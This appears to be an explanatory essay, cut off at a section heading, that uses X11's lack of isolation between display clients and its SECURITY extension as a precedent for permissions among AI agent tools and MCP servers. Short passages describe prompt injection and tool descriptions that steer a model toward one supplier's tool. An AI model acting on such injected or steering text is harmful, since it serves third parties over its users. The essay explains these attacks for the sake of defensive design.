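# X11's lack of client isolation as a precedent for permissions among AI agents and plugins

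## Display servers and AI agent hosts

The X Window System draws windows and handles keyboard and mouse input on many Unix and Linux computers. Its current version, X11, dates from 1987. All the programs on a screen share one display, and X11 does not isolate these programs, called clients, from each other. A client with permission to connect to the display can read what the user types into the others and copy what they show. The SECURITY extension, added to the protocol in 1996, only partly fixed this.

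Applications built around a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) are a newer kind of software with a similar structure. They connect the model to tools from outside suppliers. One tool reads files, another searches a company's database, and another sends messages. The suppliers may be unrelated and have no reason to trust one another, yet their tools all work through the same application and model.

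### What an X server does

An X server is a program that controls the screen, keyboard and mouse and shares them among the programs connected to it, which are called its clients. A client such as a terminal or browser opens a connection to the X server and sends it requests, for example to create a window or draw a line of text in one, rather than controlling the screen itself. The server sends back events, which are short messages reporting, for example, that the user has pressed a key or clicked the mouse, or that a window has been uncovered and the client must redraw it.

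Suppose a user has a terminal and a browser open and presses the A key. Both programs are clients of the X server, and each has already created its windows and registered for keyboard events in them. The server receives the keystroke, finds the window that has the input focus (the one where typing currently goes), and sends a key-press event to the client that registered for it there. If that client is the terminal, it interprets the event and sends the server a request to draw an A. *X Window System Protocol, Version 11* (Scheifler, 1987) gives the focus to the window under the pointer by default, unless a program has assigned it to a particular window.

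Clients can run on a different machine from the one with the screen. For example, a researcher can start a simulation on a distant computer and use its window on their own screen.

Clients also do jobs that other systems build into the display software. The window manager, which places windows and draws frames around them, is a client. *The X Window System, Version 11*, a 1990 paper by three of X's designers, Gettys, Karlton and McGregor, calls this reliance on outside programs possibly the most unusual part of X. Some clients therefore have a legitimate reason to inspect or move other clients' windows. Users also want some sharing between programs. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer selects a word in a file viewer and then presses "Set Breakpoint" in a debugger. The debugger requests the current selection, first as a file name and then as a line number, and gets back a path and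 the number 93. The two programs don't have to be built as a pair, as long as their developers agree on what those two requests mean.

### What an agent host does

An agent host is the application that runs the language model, holds the conversation and connects the model to tools. Examples include Claude Desktop, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, and the code editor Visual Studio Code.

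At each step, the host gives the model a context, which is all the text the model receives for that step: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The model then produces more text, either an answer or a tool call. A tool is a function that the host can run at the model's request, such as reading a file or querying a database. The model receives only a description of the function, which includes a name, a list of inputs, and prose written by the tool's supplier about what the tool does and when to use it.

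Many hosts now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An outside program that offers tools under this standard is called an MCP server. The protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather service as an example. The host first requests a list of tools from every connected MCP server and merges the lists into one registry for the model. When the conversation turns to the weather in San Francisco, the model produces a call that names the weather tool, the city and the preferred units. The host intercepts this call, routes it to the right server and adds the reply, which gives 68°F and partly cloudy skies, to the conversation. The model then writes its answer with the reply in its context.

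The host carries out the tool calls that the model chooses. The Model Context Protocol rules for tools recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call.

A host can get tools from several kinds of package, and people use the names loosely. An MCP server is a running program with a connection to the host. It may run on the user's machine, like a server for local files, or on the supplier's, like the one from the error-tracking company Sentry. It can offer data and reusable prompts as well as tools.

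API Evangelist's *Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference material. The host loads the full contents only when a task needs them. According to Solace's *Skills*, this keeps the standing prompt small while leaving a large library available. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and opened the format to other companies two months later, according to *Skills, on Their Own* (2026). By mid-2026, the same skill file ran unmodified in agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub.

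"Plugin" is the vaguest of these words. It usually means an add-on that a user installs in a particular host, so it describes how something is installed more than what it does. A plugin may bundle skills, tools and the settings for an MCP server. A second agent can also take the place of a tool. "Component" is a convenient name for any of these third-party additions.

### Servers, clients and hosts

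Both systems use the words "server" and "client", and the words point in opposite directions.

In X11 the server is the shared intermediary and the clients are the third-party programs. The X server is called a server because it provides a screen and keyboard to local and remote programs, though the name feels backwards to anyone who thinks of a server as a distant machine. In MCP, by contrast, the servers are the third parties and the host is the shared intermediary. Willison (2024), in the launch-day note *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, put "servers" in quotation marks and explained that they were processes the desktop app itself runs and communicates with.

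MCP also has clients, but they are parts of the host. Visual Studio Code, for example, creates one client object to connect to Sentry's MCP server and another to connect to the file server. A warning about a malicious client in X11 therefore concerns the same role as a warning about a malicious server in MCP. X11 also uses the term "host", but for a computer on a network.

| Role | X11 | MCP |
|---|---|---|
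| Shared intermediary | X server | Host |
| Third-party program | X client | MCP server |
| What the third parties share | Screen, keyboard and mouse | The model and its context |
| What the intermediary sends them | Events, such as key presses | Tool calls with their inputs |
| What they send the intermediary | Requests, such as drawing text | Tool descriptions and results |
| Meaning of "client" | A connected program | A connector inside the host, one for each MCP server |
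| Meaning of "host" | A computer on the network | The AI application |

The two senses of "client" are slightly closer in meaning than they appear in the table. Under Scheifler's strict definition, a client is a connection, so a program with several connections counts as several clients. A skill does not fit in the table because it has no connection that a host could monitor or close. Once the host loads a skill, its text is in the context with everything else.

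### Admission, isolation, steering and prompt injection

Admission is the decision whether a program or component may connect at all. By default, X11 admits programs running on the local computer and refuses those on any other machine that is not on a list. *X Window System Protocol* (Scheifler, 2004), a later edition of the standard, lists three ways the X server can respond to a new connection: accept it, refuse it or require further authentication. The core protocol does not specify which authorization methods are valid. In AI systems, the host controls which connections exist, and a user makes an admission decision by adding an MCP server to the host's settings.

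Isolation limits what a connected program or component can read from, or do to, the others. With isolation, a game running beside a browser could not read the password that the user types into a banking page. Checking every program carefully when it connects does not provide isolation, because the system may still let the accepted programs do anything to each other. Isolation is a goal of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose architecture lists among its principles that servers should not see into one another.

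Steering means causing a model or another component to act differently, whether or not any data leaks. For example, a flight-search tool's description might lead the model to choose that tool over a rival's every time, even though the tool's supplier learns nothing about the rival or its customers. A rule about who may read what would not prevent this.

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in a tool description, tool result or document as an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a line addressed to AI assistants, and the model acts on that line. Prompt injection is one way of steering a model, and it can also cause a leak if the instruction is to pass on something that the model can see and the attacker cannot.

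### What each system was for

Work on X11 began in late spring 1986, and a sample implementation became available in fall 1987. Its predecessor, X10, had spread quickly, but among other limits, it could not handle displays with more than 16 bits per pixel and ruled out some styles of window management. Gettys and colleagues list eight major goals for the redesign, most of which concern graphics, efficiency and room for later extensions. One goal is to let clients exchange information through cut and paste, but none is about protecting clients from each other.

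Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Until then, developers who wanted a model to use a company's files or chat system had to build a separate connector for each source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single standard to replace these connectors. It presented isolation as a limitation rather than a safeguard, saying that even the best models were "constrained by their isolation from data". The Agentic AI Foundation describes the protocol's first setting as a single AI application connected to a local server process. By the release of the July 2026 version, the main MCP development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

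X and MCP were both designed to connect programs, and their designers kept both standards narrow. Scheifler meant the X protocol to provide "mechanism, not policy". Gettys and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, a client might work correctly by itself and still not coexist properly with others on the same server. MCP covers the exchange of context between programs and leaves each host to decide how to use the model and manage what goes into the context.

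If display servers and AI agent hosts are both intermediaries for many programs that have no reason to trust each other, experience with X11 may show what agent hosts need. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of the two, so any case for it has to draw on two separate literatures. The case also rests on a single precedent. Phil Karlton, one of X11's designers, used to say that the only thing worse than generalizing from one example is generalizing from none, and X11 provides almost four decades of use to learn from.

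## What a connected X11 client can do to other clients

Any connected client can register to receive the key presses in another client's window. If a client does this to a terminal's window, the X server sends each key press to both programs, and the user sees only the terminal respond.

X11 does have security checks, but they come earlier, when a client asks to connect.

### How X11 decides who may connect

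OpenBSD's *Xsecurity* manual page describes five ways to control access to an X display. The simplest is a list of machines. Any program on a listed machine may connect, no matter who runs it, so this method suits a machine that only one person can log in to, or a group of people who all trust each other.

Two methods of deciding which clients may connect use a secret. In one, the login program generates a random 128-bit value called a cookie, gives it to the X server and saves a copy in the user's home directory. A client that presents the right cookie may connect. The cookie travels over the network unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can copy and use it. In the other method, the client avoids this by using a key it shares with the server to encrypt a short message that includes the current time.

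The last two methods can identify the user. One uses a Sun Microsystems system for secure calls between machines, which gives the server the name of the person running the program. The other can look up which account a local program belongs to through the operating system.

Some of these methods are much weaker than others. Gettys (2002), one of X's designers, called the cookie "pretty lame" in a message to other developers. He blamed the US government for making it impossible to work with cryptography when X was new, and added that the designers had left room for better methods.

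Better checks on the connecting machine or user would still not have separated the programs on one person's screen, because these programs often run on the same machine under the same account. Any program that can read the user's cookie file can connect, and ordinarily that means any program the user starts. Once connected, all clients have equal access to everything on the display. Kahn's *Safe Use of X Window System Protocol Across a Firewall*, a paper for a 1995 USENIX security symposium, described this as a "total lack of access control within the X environment".

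### Wiggins's five threats

Wiggins (1996) wrote *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* for the X Consortium, which maintained X at the time. He assumed that a malicious client had already connected, then went through the protocol's 120 or so requests and noted what harm the client could do with each.

Wiggins first had to decide who owns what. A key press has no obvious owner, since the user produces it, the server receives it and several clients may get a copy. He assigned key presses to the client with the input focus and mouse events to the client whose window is under the pointer. In his scheme, anything else that exists in the server because of a client's actions belongs to that client.

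Theft, the first of Wiggins's five threats, means obtaining another client's information without that client's explicit permission. By this definition, a game that reads a password typed into a browser is stealing it from the browser, even though the protocol allows this. Copying the picture in another client's window is also theft. Wiggins deliberately kept the definition broad. He expected it to include some cases that nobody would care to stop, and preferred to remove those later.

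Denial of service means preventing another client or the user from doing something. For example, a client can take over the keyboard and mouse and never release them. Spoofing means imitating another client, as when a program displays a copy of another program's password prompt. Wiggins considered spoofing a significant danger only if the user could be persuaded to interact with the copy.

The other two threats, destruction and alteration, both involve damage to another client's information. The client or user is likely to notice destruction, for example because a window disappears, but probably won't notice alteration. Wiggins's smallest example of alteration is a change to a single pixel, and a more practical one is a client that changes which fonts the others receive. He admitted that the distinction between destruction and alteration is subjective. He also noted that security writers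 often consider alteration worse, because people may keep using the altered data for a long time and do more damage each time.

Wiggins thought some leaks were too small to fix or would take too many resources to fix. For example, having to redraw a newly uncovered part of its window reveals to a client roughly where another window was. He proposed leaving this alone because the only remedy he could think of would probably use too much of the server's memory.

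A client can also send other clients fake events, such as key presses that the user never made. Wiggins listed this without assigning it to any of the five threats, and it fits none of them well. It is the closest thing in X11 to steering, and Kahn took it very seriously. In one of his examples, an outside program sends fake mouse clicks to a mail reader, making it email the user's files to somebody. Fake key presses could also run commands in a terminal as though the user had typed them. Most terminals of the xterm family ignored fake events by default, but Kahn warned that an attacker might be able to change such settings from outside. Many X programs accepted new settings while running, and a hostile client could use this to make another program's "Save & Exit" button exit without saving.

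### Why the protocol allowed it

Like window managers, a lot of ordinary desktop software acts on other clients' windows. These programs differ in how much access they need.

| Use | What it involves | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Window manager | Moving, resizing and framing every window | Broad, all the time |
| Accessibility tools | Reading from, or typing into, whatever program the user is in | Broad, all the time |
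| Screen capture | Copying the picture in other windows | Broad, but brief |
| Global shortcuts | Receiving one key combination wherever the user is typing | Narrow |
| Input methods, such as those for Japanese | Exchanging messages with the program that is receiving text | Narrow |
| Copy and paste | Getting one selection from one other program | Narrow |
| Drag and drop | Finding windows that accept a drop and reading a few facts about them | Narrow |

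A window manager must control every window. It also needs to see their contents if it shows live previews, but a basic one doesn't. Wiggins proposed trusting window managers completely, without distinguishing between controlling windows and seeing what is in them.

Accessibility tools are harder to restrict. In a set of slides, Keith Packard, a longtime X developer, listed some simple fixes, including sending key presses only to the window's owner and turning off the facilities for generating fake ones, but objected that they break accessibility. A user who can't operate a keyboard may depend on a program that generates key presses for all the others.

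Wiggins ran into trouble even with several of the narrow uses. When a user pastes text, the program holding the text has to write it onto a window belonging to the program receiving it, so a rule against changing other clients' windows would stop people from pasting. Wiggins also wanted to forbid the invisible windows that an attacker could use to intercept typing. But the drag-and-drop system in Motif, a widely used toolkit for building X programs, created a similar-looking tiny window beyond the edge of the screen to store some data.

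Kahn pointed out that one client can ask another for its selected text without the user having done anything. A paste request looks the same to the server whether the user pressed a key or a hostile program sent it on its own. Limiting a client to pasting is therefore not enough, because the server also needs a way to check that the user wants each paste.

But most programs need none of this access, and Kahn had practical evidence of this. His employer, the research organisation MITRE, didn't let staff display programs from outside machines on their office screens. He and his colleagues built a filter between outside programs and the X server that blocked requests involving other clients' windows. The prototype took about 12 weeks of staff time. It reduced the server's top speed by about 7% on a mix of drawing tests, and a typical user on an office network couldn't notice the difference.

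Many programs ran through the filter, but some harmless ones broke its rules. For example, the image viewer Xv looked at other programs' windows to find out which window manager was in use. Blocking the request tended to crash programs like this, so the filter sent back a false reply indicating that the viewer was alone on the screen. The filter also stopped outside programs from exchanging text with inside ones by copy and paste, which Kahn called the greatest drawback of the policy.

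### Two decades of rediscovery

X specialists knew about the weakness from early on. Wiggins's references include a 1989 paper from Sun on "a Less INsecure X server", published two years after X11. Programmers and users still kept discovering the problem for themselves.

In May 2002, Cameron, who worked at Sun, reported what he called a "fairly nasty hole" to the developers of GNOME, a desktop for Linux and Unix (*X-windows security in Gnome*, 2002). Some programs take exclusive hold of the keyboard while the user enters a password, and the terminal program xterm had a menu entry for doing this called "Secure Keyboard". Cameron had found that other clients could still read the keystrokes. When he asked X developers, they told him that taking hold of the keyboard had never been a security feature.

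Most of the replies were about who should be able to connect to the display. Pennington (2002) wrote that gnome-terminal had no "Secure Keyboard" feature because the feature didn't work. He added that if attackers can connect to your display, "you are screwed", so "Don't let them connect." Zawinski (2002) thought a firewall would be much easier than changing every program that handles passwords. Gettys, however, called "don't do that" a bit of a cop-out as an answer to people who had switched off access control, and wanted the software to warn them.

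Cox (2002) argued for isolation, writing that it becomes "really very important" when untrusted programs and secure data are on the same screen. In another message, he suggested that the Mozilla browser might use X's security features to partition its plugins a bit more. Kaminsky (2002), responding to the same discussion on another list, called reading keystrokes across windows "far and away the largest security issue with X".

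Three years later, Weimer's *Reminder* (2005) repeated Cameron's warning on the security list Bugtraq. It traced the point about exclusive hold of the keyboard to a November 1994 posting. By 2005, the xterm manual had a careful caveat, but the documentation or source code of other programs still showed that their developers believed an exclusive hold gave protection. Weimer concluded that user manuals should not suggest that it is safe to run trusted and untrusted clients on one display.

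Joanna Rutkowska, a security researcher who was building an operating system called Qubes, made the best-known complaint in *Linux Security Circus on GUI Isolation*, posted on the blog The Invisible Things in April 2011. She asked readers to imagine a word processor and "a stupid Tetris game" on the same screen. She wrote that there is no isolation between the two, even if they run under different user accounts or inside a sandbox (a set of limits that the operating system puts on a program). Readers could confirm this in a few minutes by running a standard diagnostic program with ordinary rights, which would display the keys they pressed in other windows, including the administrator's password.

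One reader commented, "Welcome to 1987." Others objected that X's designers had built good software for the conditions of their time. Rutkowska agreed, and said that was why she had put Linux rather than X in the title. She thought the Linux community had adopted an old design without asking whether it still suited the way people used computers. Another reader had found a password prompt that the diagnostic program couldn't read. Rutkowska guessed that the prompt was taking exclusive control of the keyboard, a measure that Cameron and Weimer had warned against relying on.

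*GUI/App level isolation in Xserver/Linux* (marek, 2011), filed that June as bug 38517, proposed that the X server send each key press only to the program with the focus. marek was willing to lose global shortcuts or to exempt certain key combinations. Daniel Stone, an X developer, replied that the change would also break brightness keys, pop-up menus, the clipboard, many input methods "and a whole lot else", and that offering a "please break my desktop badly" option was impractical. He added that X already had security features, though nobody had bothered to use the older one, and advised against running untrusted programs at all.

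The tracker lists the bug as "RESOLVED WORKSFORME", a label that usually means developers couldn't reproduce a fault, though nobody disputed the behaviour here. marek accepted Stone's list of problems but still thought a default installation should protect people. He had looked for instructions on using the older feature and found nothing useful.

Stone was right about the proposal as marek first put it, but several items on his list need very little access. A brightness control has to receive one key and can work without receiving the letters of a password. The list shows that X needed exceptions for particular uses, not that every client needs to read everything.

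### "The battle is already lost"

X's defenders had a better argument than the one about broken shortcuts. In another message of the 2002 exchange, Zawinski wrote that if an attacker can run programs under his account, "the battle is already lost". Without needing X, such a program could change his startup files or replace his login tools with versions that mail his passwords to someone. On a traditional Unix desktop, all the programs on the screen ran as one user, who had chosen to install them, and the operating system gave them all access to the same files.

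Cameron replied that reading keys through X is much less work. The attacker only has to get the user to run one small program, which needs no special permissions, changes nothing important on the disk and is hard to detect. This is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't refute Zawinski. A program with full access to a user's files can still do what he described, and isolating the windows would only remove the easiest route. Stone's bug reply also supports the defence by pointing out that a fake web browser can send the user's passwords to a criminal without looking at any other window, because the user types them into it willingly.

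The defence assumes that a hostile program can already access the user's files, so it holds for programs that run on the user's machine, under the user's account and without a sandbox. If a program can't access those files, its X connection may be the most valuable access it has.

Remote programs are the oldest example. Lanza (2001), in *Older SSH clients do not allow users to disable X11 forwarding*, warned that early versions of SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, let the remote computer connect to the user's display without notifying the user. A malicious computer could then monitor keystrokes, even though logging in to it had not given it free access to the user's files. Current SSH software leaves X11 forwarding off by default. Arch Linux's *ssh_config* still advises caution about enabling it, because anyone who can bypass file permissions on the remote computer can access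 the local display.

The display can also connect two remote machines. Kahn imagined a user with one program running on a sponsor's computer and another on a college's, both open on the same display. Someone else at the college might be able to attack the sponsor's computer through that display, although neither machine had granted the other any access.

Sandboxing an X11 client does not necessarily stop it from spying on other clients on the same machine. In April 2016, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, introduced snaps, a package format that its makers promoted as keeping applications apart. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, responded by modifying an old program that displays a picture of a teddy bear. Hackaday's *This Teddy Bear Steals Your Ubuntu Secrets* (2016) reported that the modified program could record what the user typed in other programs and upload the passwords, and that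 Garrett published a harmless version as a demonstration. Security Affairs quoted him as saying that X has "no real concept of different levels of application trust".

Commenters on the Hackaday article repeated the old defence that Linux doesn't shield one user's programs from each other anyway, and that people shouldn't install things they don't trust. The first point was out of date for snaps. According to the Linux news site LWN, a snap needed the user's manual approval before it could open files in the home directory. LWN did not list X11 among the features that needed such approval, so a snap could be unable to read a document on disk but still able to read it as the user typed it. On trust, another commenter asked what ordinary users should do when the software they want isn't in the official collection and they can't judge source code.

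Tim Starling published a method for running untrusted code on a Linux workstation, but later admitted in *X11 security isolation* (2016) that programs inside his sandbox could still log keystrokes and take screenshots. He called this "quite a nasty error on my part".

Shutting off X access doesn't guarantee privacy either. *XReallyEvilTeddy* (2016), a reply to Garrett on GNOME's blogs, pointed out that programs leak information through timing, power use and the like, which another program on the same machine can sometimes detect. The post went too far in concluding that it would be naïve to think newer display systems really have better security. Such attacks exist, but the author had not built one to read keystrokes, while reading them through X took no skill. The post does show that isolating windows protects a user only as well as the rest of the sandbox does.

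Ubuntu fell back on having its staff review snaps that used X11 before admitting them to the official store, but nobody reviewed snaps that users got elsewhere. A reply in the Snap forum thread *Security concerns about user data in ~/snap/* conceded that X11 offers a way out of the sandbox and advised users to install X11 snaps only from publishers they trust.

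## The SECURITY extension and its two classes of client

The SECURITY extension lets an X server accept a program without giving it full access to the display. It divides clients into two classes, trusted and untrusted. Trusted clients keep all the access X11 clients have always had, and the server protects them from untrusted ones. For example, a user could run a downloaded game as an untrusted client and type a password into a trusted terminal without the game reading it.

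Wiggins's May 1996 catalogue of threats was also the draft for this design, because he proposed a defence for most of them. *Security Extension Specification* (Wiggins, 1996) set out the finished standard that November.

### Six possible responses

When a client attempts something threatening, the server has options besides obeying or refusing. Wiggins listed six responses, roughly in order of severity. The examples here are defences he proposed for particular requests.

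| Response | When it is suitable | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the request normally | The threat is too small to worry about | Checking whether any client has registered a certain name |
| Carry it out in a modified form | No condition given | Copying the client's own window, with overlapping trusted windows blotted out |
| Ask the user | Sparingly | None |
| Ignore the request | The client probably won't notice, or probably meant no harm | Moving the pointer while it is outside the client's windows |
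| Return an error | The client would probably crash anyway, or probably meant harm | Drawing in another client's window |
| Kill the client | The client is certainly hostile | None |

Wiggins wanted the server to ask the user only rarely because frequent questions would hurt performance. He did not mention a second reason, that people who face many questions stop reading them.

He started with strict rules. He expected them to interfere with some important programs and planned to loosen them selectively as those cases turned up.

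The draft also relied on a "security manager", a separate program working with the server. It would keep a small window on screen that showed whether the user's typing was going to a trusted or an untrusted client, and no other program could cover it. This window was the main defence against fake password prompts. The security manager would also help with copy and paste.

### How a client becomes untrusted

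A program that launches other programs requests a new authorization from the server. This launcher can set a trust level, a time limit and whether the server notifies it when the authorization ends. By default, the authorization is untrusted and has a limit of 60 seconds. The server returns an identification number and a cookie, the same kind of secret value that ordinary clients use. The launcher passes the cookie to the new program, which uses it to connect.

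At that point, the server copies the trust level into its record of the client. *Security Extension Server Design Draft* (Wiggins, 1996) explains that the server would need to look up the trust level often.

The 60-second time limit applies only while no client is using the authorization, so a program that connects within the first 60 seconds can stay connected indefinitely. When the last client disconnects, the 60 seconds start again, and the server deletes the authorization if no client connects in that time. If the limit is set to zero, the authorization never expires.

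The launcher can also revoke the authorization, which makes the server disconnect every client using it and refuse later attempts to connect with it. None of the extension's three requests lowers the trust level of a running client, so a user who becomes suspicious of a trusted program can't demote it and keep using it.

Untrusted clients should not have access to the SECURITY extension itself. Otherwise, one of them could request a trusted authorization and reconnect with that.

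The untrusted default applies only to authorizations that a program requests in this way. A client that connects with the display's ordinary cookie is trusted, and desktop programs normally connect like that. As Packard wrote in *Securing X*, "Most clients are trusted". If all the clients on a display are trusted, the extension does not isolate them from one another.

### What the server withholds from untrusted clients

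The server works out which clients would receive a key press, given the current focus and pointer position. If none of them is untrusted, the user must be typing into something trusted, so the server restricts what untrusted clients can do with the keyboard. It tells them that no keys are down, and if they try to take exclusive hold of the keyboard, it replies that another program already has it. It also ignores their attempts to take the focus and disables any global shortcuts they have registered. Untrusted clients can't change the keyboard's settings at any time. Wiggins acknowledged that one established way for programs to take the focus would stop working for untrusted ones.

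The test doesn't cover the simplest attack, in which a client registers for the key presses in another client's window. A broader rule prevents this. Every window, stored picture and font in the server has an identification number, which clients use in their requests. If an untrusted client gives the number of something that belongs to a trusted client, the server replies that no such thing exists, so guessing numbers doesn't reveal which ones are in use.

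This rule also stops an untrusted client from directly copying the contents of a trusted window. Wiggins closed two indirect routes as well. A client can create a window with no background, which keeps whatever was on the screen behind it, and then copy that. The server now gives such a window a background. A client can also copy its own window while another partly covers it, and some servers used to include the covering window in the copy. For untrusted clients, the server must fill the covered area with a pattern.

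The rule for copy and paste is blunter. An untrusted client that requests text the user has selected in a trusted client gets nothing. This blocks the unprompted requests that worried Kahn, but it also blocks every paste the user does want from a trusted client into an untrusted one.

X has many optional protocol extensions, for features such as 3D graphics, and the server treats each one as secure or insecure. An extension is secure if there is no known serious way for an untrusted client to use it to steal, change or destroy trusted clients' data. The server hides insecure extensions from untrusted clients and refuses any request from those clients to use them. In the Wiggins server design, every extension counts as insecure until its developers declare it secure.

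The standard also provided for filters like the one Kahn built at MITRE. Before forwarding an outside program's connection, a filter can check that the X server has the SECURITY extension and treats certain other extensions as insecure. If either check fails, the filter can refuse the connection.

### Changes between the draft and the standard

In the six months between the two documents, some rules became looser and others stricter.

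| Matter | Draft, May 1996 | Standard, November 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the windows on the screen | Leave out trusted clients' windows | No restriction |
| Finding a window's size and position | Refuse for trusted windows | No restriction |
| Invisible windows placed directly on the screen | Refuse | Allow |
| Sending events to trusted windows | Allow one type, which programs use for messages | Refuse |
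| Pasting from a trusted client | Allow, with help from the security manager | Refuse |
| Reading and changing window properties | Refuse, perhaps with a list of exceptions | Leave the choice to each server |

The standard gives no reason for letting untrusted clients list all the windows, but the draft had mentioned a likely one, supporting drag and drop. By listing the windows, an untrusted client can learn how many there are and where they are, but not what they show, so the leak is small compared with reading passwords.

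A more serious problem is that an untrusted client can put an invisible window over a trusted one and receive the user's keystrokes, if the display sends typing to whatever window is under the pointer. The keyboard test doesn't prevent this, because the untrusted client really would be receiving the key press. The user would probably notice that nothing they typed appeared in the trusted program, since the attacker can't pass the keys on to it. The draft's security manager would have given a clearer warning, but the standard defines no requests to support a security manager.

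A window property is a named piece of data attached to a window, such as the window's title or text being pasted from one program into another. Wiggins decided that access to properties was "not amenable to a fixed policy", because programs used them in so many ways and some of the data was much more sensitive than the rest. In an example from his draft, drag and drop in Motif needed access to four properties that he could name and to others whose names were not fixed, so even a careful list of exceptions would have missed some.

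The standard therefore lets the server choose, for each property of a trusted window, whether to allow an untrusted client access, ignore the request or return an error. The server may also hide a property, but it must then hide it everywhere, including in lists of properties and in notices of changes. The X Consortium's own server left the choice to a configuration file and could not hide properties.

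Neither document offered a solution to denial of service. The draft proposed limiting how much of the server's memory each client could use, but postponed this to a later release. The server's memory allocation code had no way to identify the client it was allocating for, and many other parts of the server would not have handled a failed allocation properly.

### Untrusted clients can spy on each other

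The extension stops an untrusted client from using resources that belong to trusted clients, but it deliberately lets untrusted clients use each other's resources. This is its biggest limit. If a user runs a game and a chat program as untrusted, the game can read chat messages as the user types them.

Wiggins described two groups as the initial design and wanted "a growth path to multiple (more than two) groups". He left room for this in the server, where one replaceable function decides whether a client may use a resource. The function receives the client, the resource and the type of access requested (read, write or destroy). Another developer could have put finer rules there, but a program requesting an authorization could still choose only between trusted and untrusted.

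Among *n* clients there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs in which one client could spy on another, since A spying on B and B spying on A are separate possibilities. If *t* clients are trusted and *u* are untrusted, the extension blocks the *t* × *u* pairs in which an untrusted client would spy on a trusted one. With two trusted and four untrusted clients, it blocks 8 of the 30 pairs and leaves 22 open.

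| Spying client | Client it spies on | Pairs | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Trusted | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| Untrusted | Another untrusted client | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0 |
| Trusted | Untrusted | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 |
| Trusted | Another trusted client | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 30 | 8 |

Moving one client from untrusted to trusted leaves three of each, which is the best split for six clients and closes 9 of the 30 pairs. For any even number of clients *n*, an equal split is best and closes *n* / (4(*n* − 1)) of the pairs. That share is 30% for six clients and about 26% for twenty, and it falls towards a quarter as *n* grows.

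These shares make the extension look somewhat worse than it is, because trusted clients keep their access by design. A window manager, for instance, needs it. Trusted clients do the spying in 10 of the example's 22 open pairs, so only the other 12 are a shortfall. The server would have closed those 12 as well, for a total of 20 rather than 8, if each untrusted client had been in its own group.

The shortfall grows as users run more untrusted programs. With two trusted and ten untrusted clients, there are 110 pairs in which an untrusted client could spy on another client, and the extension blocks spying in 20 of them.

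Some pairs of clients matter much more than others. If the trusted clients are a password manager and a terminal for administering the machine, protecting those two may be most of what the user wants. A web browser is harder to classify. It runs code from strangers, which is a reason to make it untrusted, but people also type their bank passwords into it, which is a reason to protect it from other untrusted programs. With only two classes, the user has to choose between restricting the browser and protecting it.

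### Trusted and untrusted forwarding in SSH

Many people first came across the extension through SSH's X11 forwarding, which connects programs on a remote computer to the user's display. Trusted forwarding gives these programs full access. For untrusted forwarding, SSH obtains an untrusted authorization from the X server, which the remote programs use to connect.

OpenSSH, the usual version of SSH on Linux, introduced untrusted forwarding in version 3.8, in early 2004. By March, Colin Watson, who packaged OpenSSH for the Linux distribution Debian, had received "a flood of bug reports and confusion". One cause was the cookie's two-minute time limit. On a slow connection, the cookie could expire while the user was off doing something else. Watson asked the OpenSSH developers whether it would be crazy to make trusted forwarding Debian's default "for a while until this becomes more mature".

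Miller (2004) replied in *ForwardX11Trusted* that some of the maturing had to happen outside SSH, that the X software had a "very coarse security policy", and that toolkits and applications had to stop "blindly assuming that every action is possible". A month later, someone reported that forwarding made some programs crash. In *X forwarding crashes on some applications*, mouring (2004) answered, "This is not a bug", and quoted the manual's description of untrusted clients.

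Watson's "while" has lasted more than twenty years, and trusted forwarding is still Debian's default. *debian-config.patch* (Watson, Allbery and Boccassi, 2014) turns off untrusted forwarding by default "because too many programs currently crash in this mode". The patch is still in Debian's OpenSSH 10.2 package, with a note that the default may change if programs improve. openSUSE's *openssh-7.7p1-X11_trusted_forwarding.patch* makes the same change and includes a warning about stolen keystrokes.

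OpenSSH itself never changed its default. When a user turns on X11 forwarding, it treats remote programs as untrusted, according to OpenBSD's current *ssh_config* manual page. It also refuses new X11 connections after 20 minutes unless the user changes or removes that limit. So the same forwarding request gives a remote program restricted access under OpenSSH's defaults and full access under Debian's.

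In a 2015 Debian mailing-list thread, one user was "astonished" to learn that avoiding the option for trusted forwarding had given no protection. The user had missed Debian's note about this for a decade. Another participant agreed that the default was badly chosen, but added that forwarding X11 is generally a bad idea for security anyway.

Mitchell (2014), in *OpenSSH client config enables ForwardX11Trusted by default for all users*, asked Red Hat to reverse its version of the change. A comment in Red Hat's settings file justified trusted forwarding on the grounds that "virtually no X11 client supports the untrusted mode correctly". Mitchell thought this was out of date, since many programs ran without trusted forwarding. Jakub Jelen, who handled the report for Red Hat, traced the setting back to at least 2006, when the priority was to have things working. He asked for current evidence about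 the extension. Mitchell found nothing recent, and Jelen had found only an article almost ten years old that described the extension as mostly working, so neither knew how many programs still failed.

Jelen then found that Red Hat had left the SECURITY extension out of the X server in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, so untrusted forwarding could not work there at all. The company considered restoring the extension, as it had done in version 6, but didn't. Jelen closed the report in November 2017 without changing the setting. He hoped that by the next time someone asked, people would be using a secure display system such as Wayland, a newer alternative to X11.

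The missing extension had also exposed a flaw in SSH. According to Debian's *CVE-2016-1908*, versions of OpenSSH before 7.2 mishandled a failure to create the untrusted cookie, so remote programs could get trusted access even when the user had asked for restricted access. On Red Hat's systems, this happened because the X server's start-up settings admitted any program running under the user's own account, and forwarded connections counted as such. Current versions refuse to forward the connection if they can't create the cookie.

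Jelen (2016), in *ssh -X and "ForwardX11Trusted no" break most applications*, thought the distributions had made the problem permanent. Once they had effectively turned off untrusted forwarding, "there was no reason for application developers to fix these problems". He added that X's developers had disabled the extension by default in 2007 in favour of a more general framework for access rules.

### Peter Hofmann's trial

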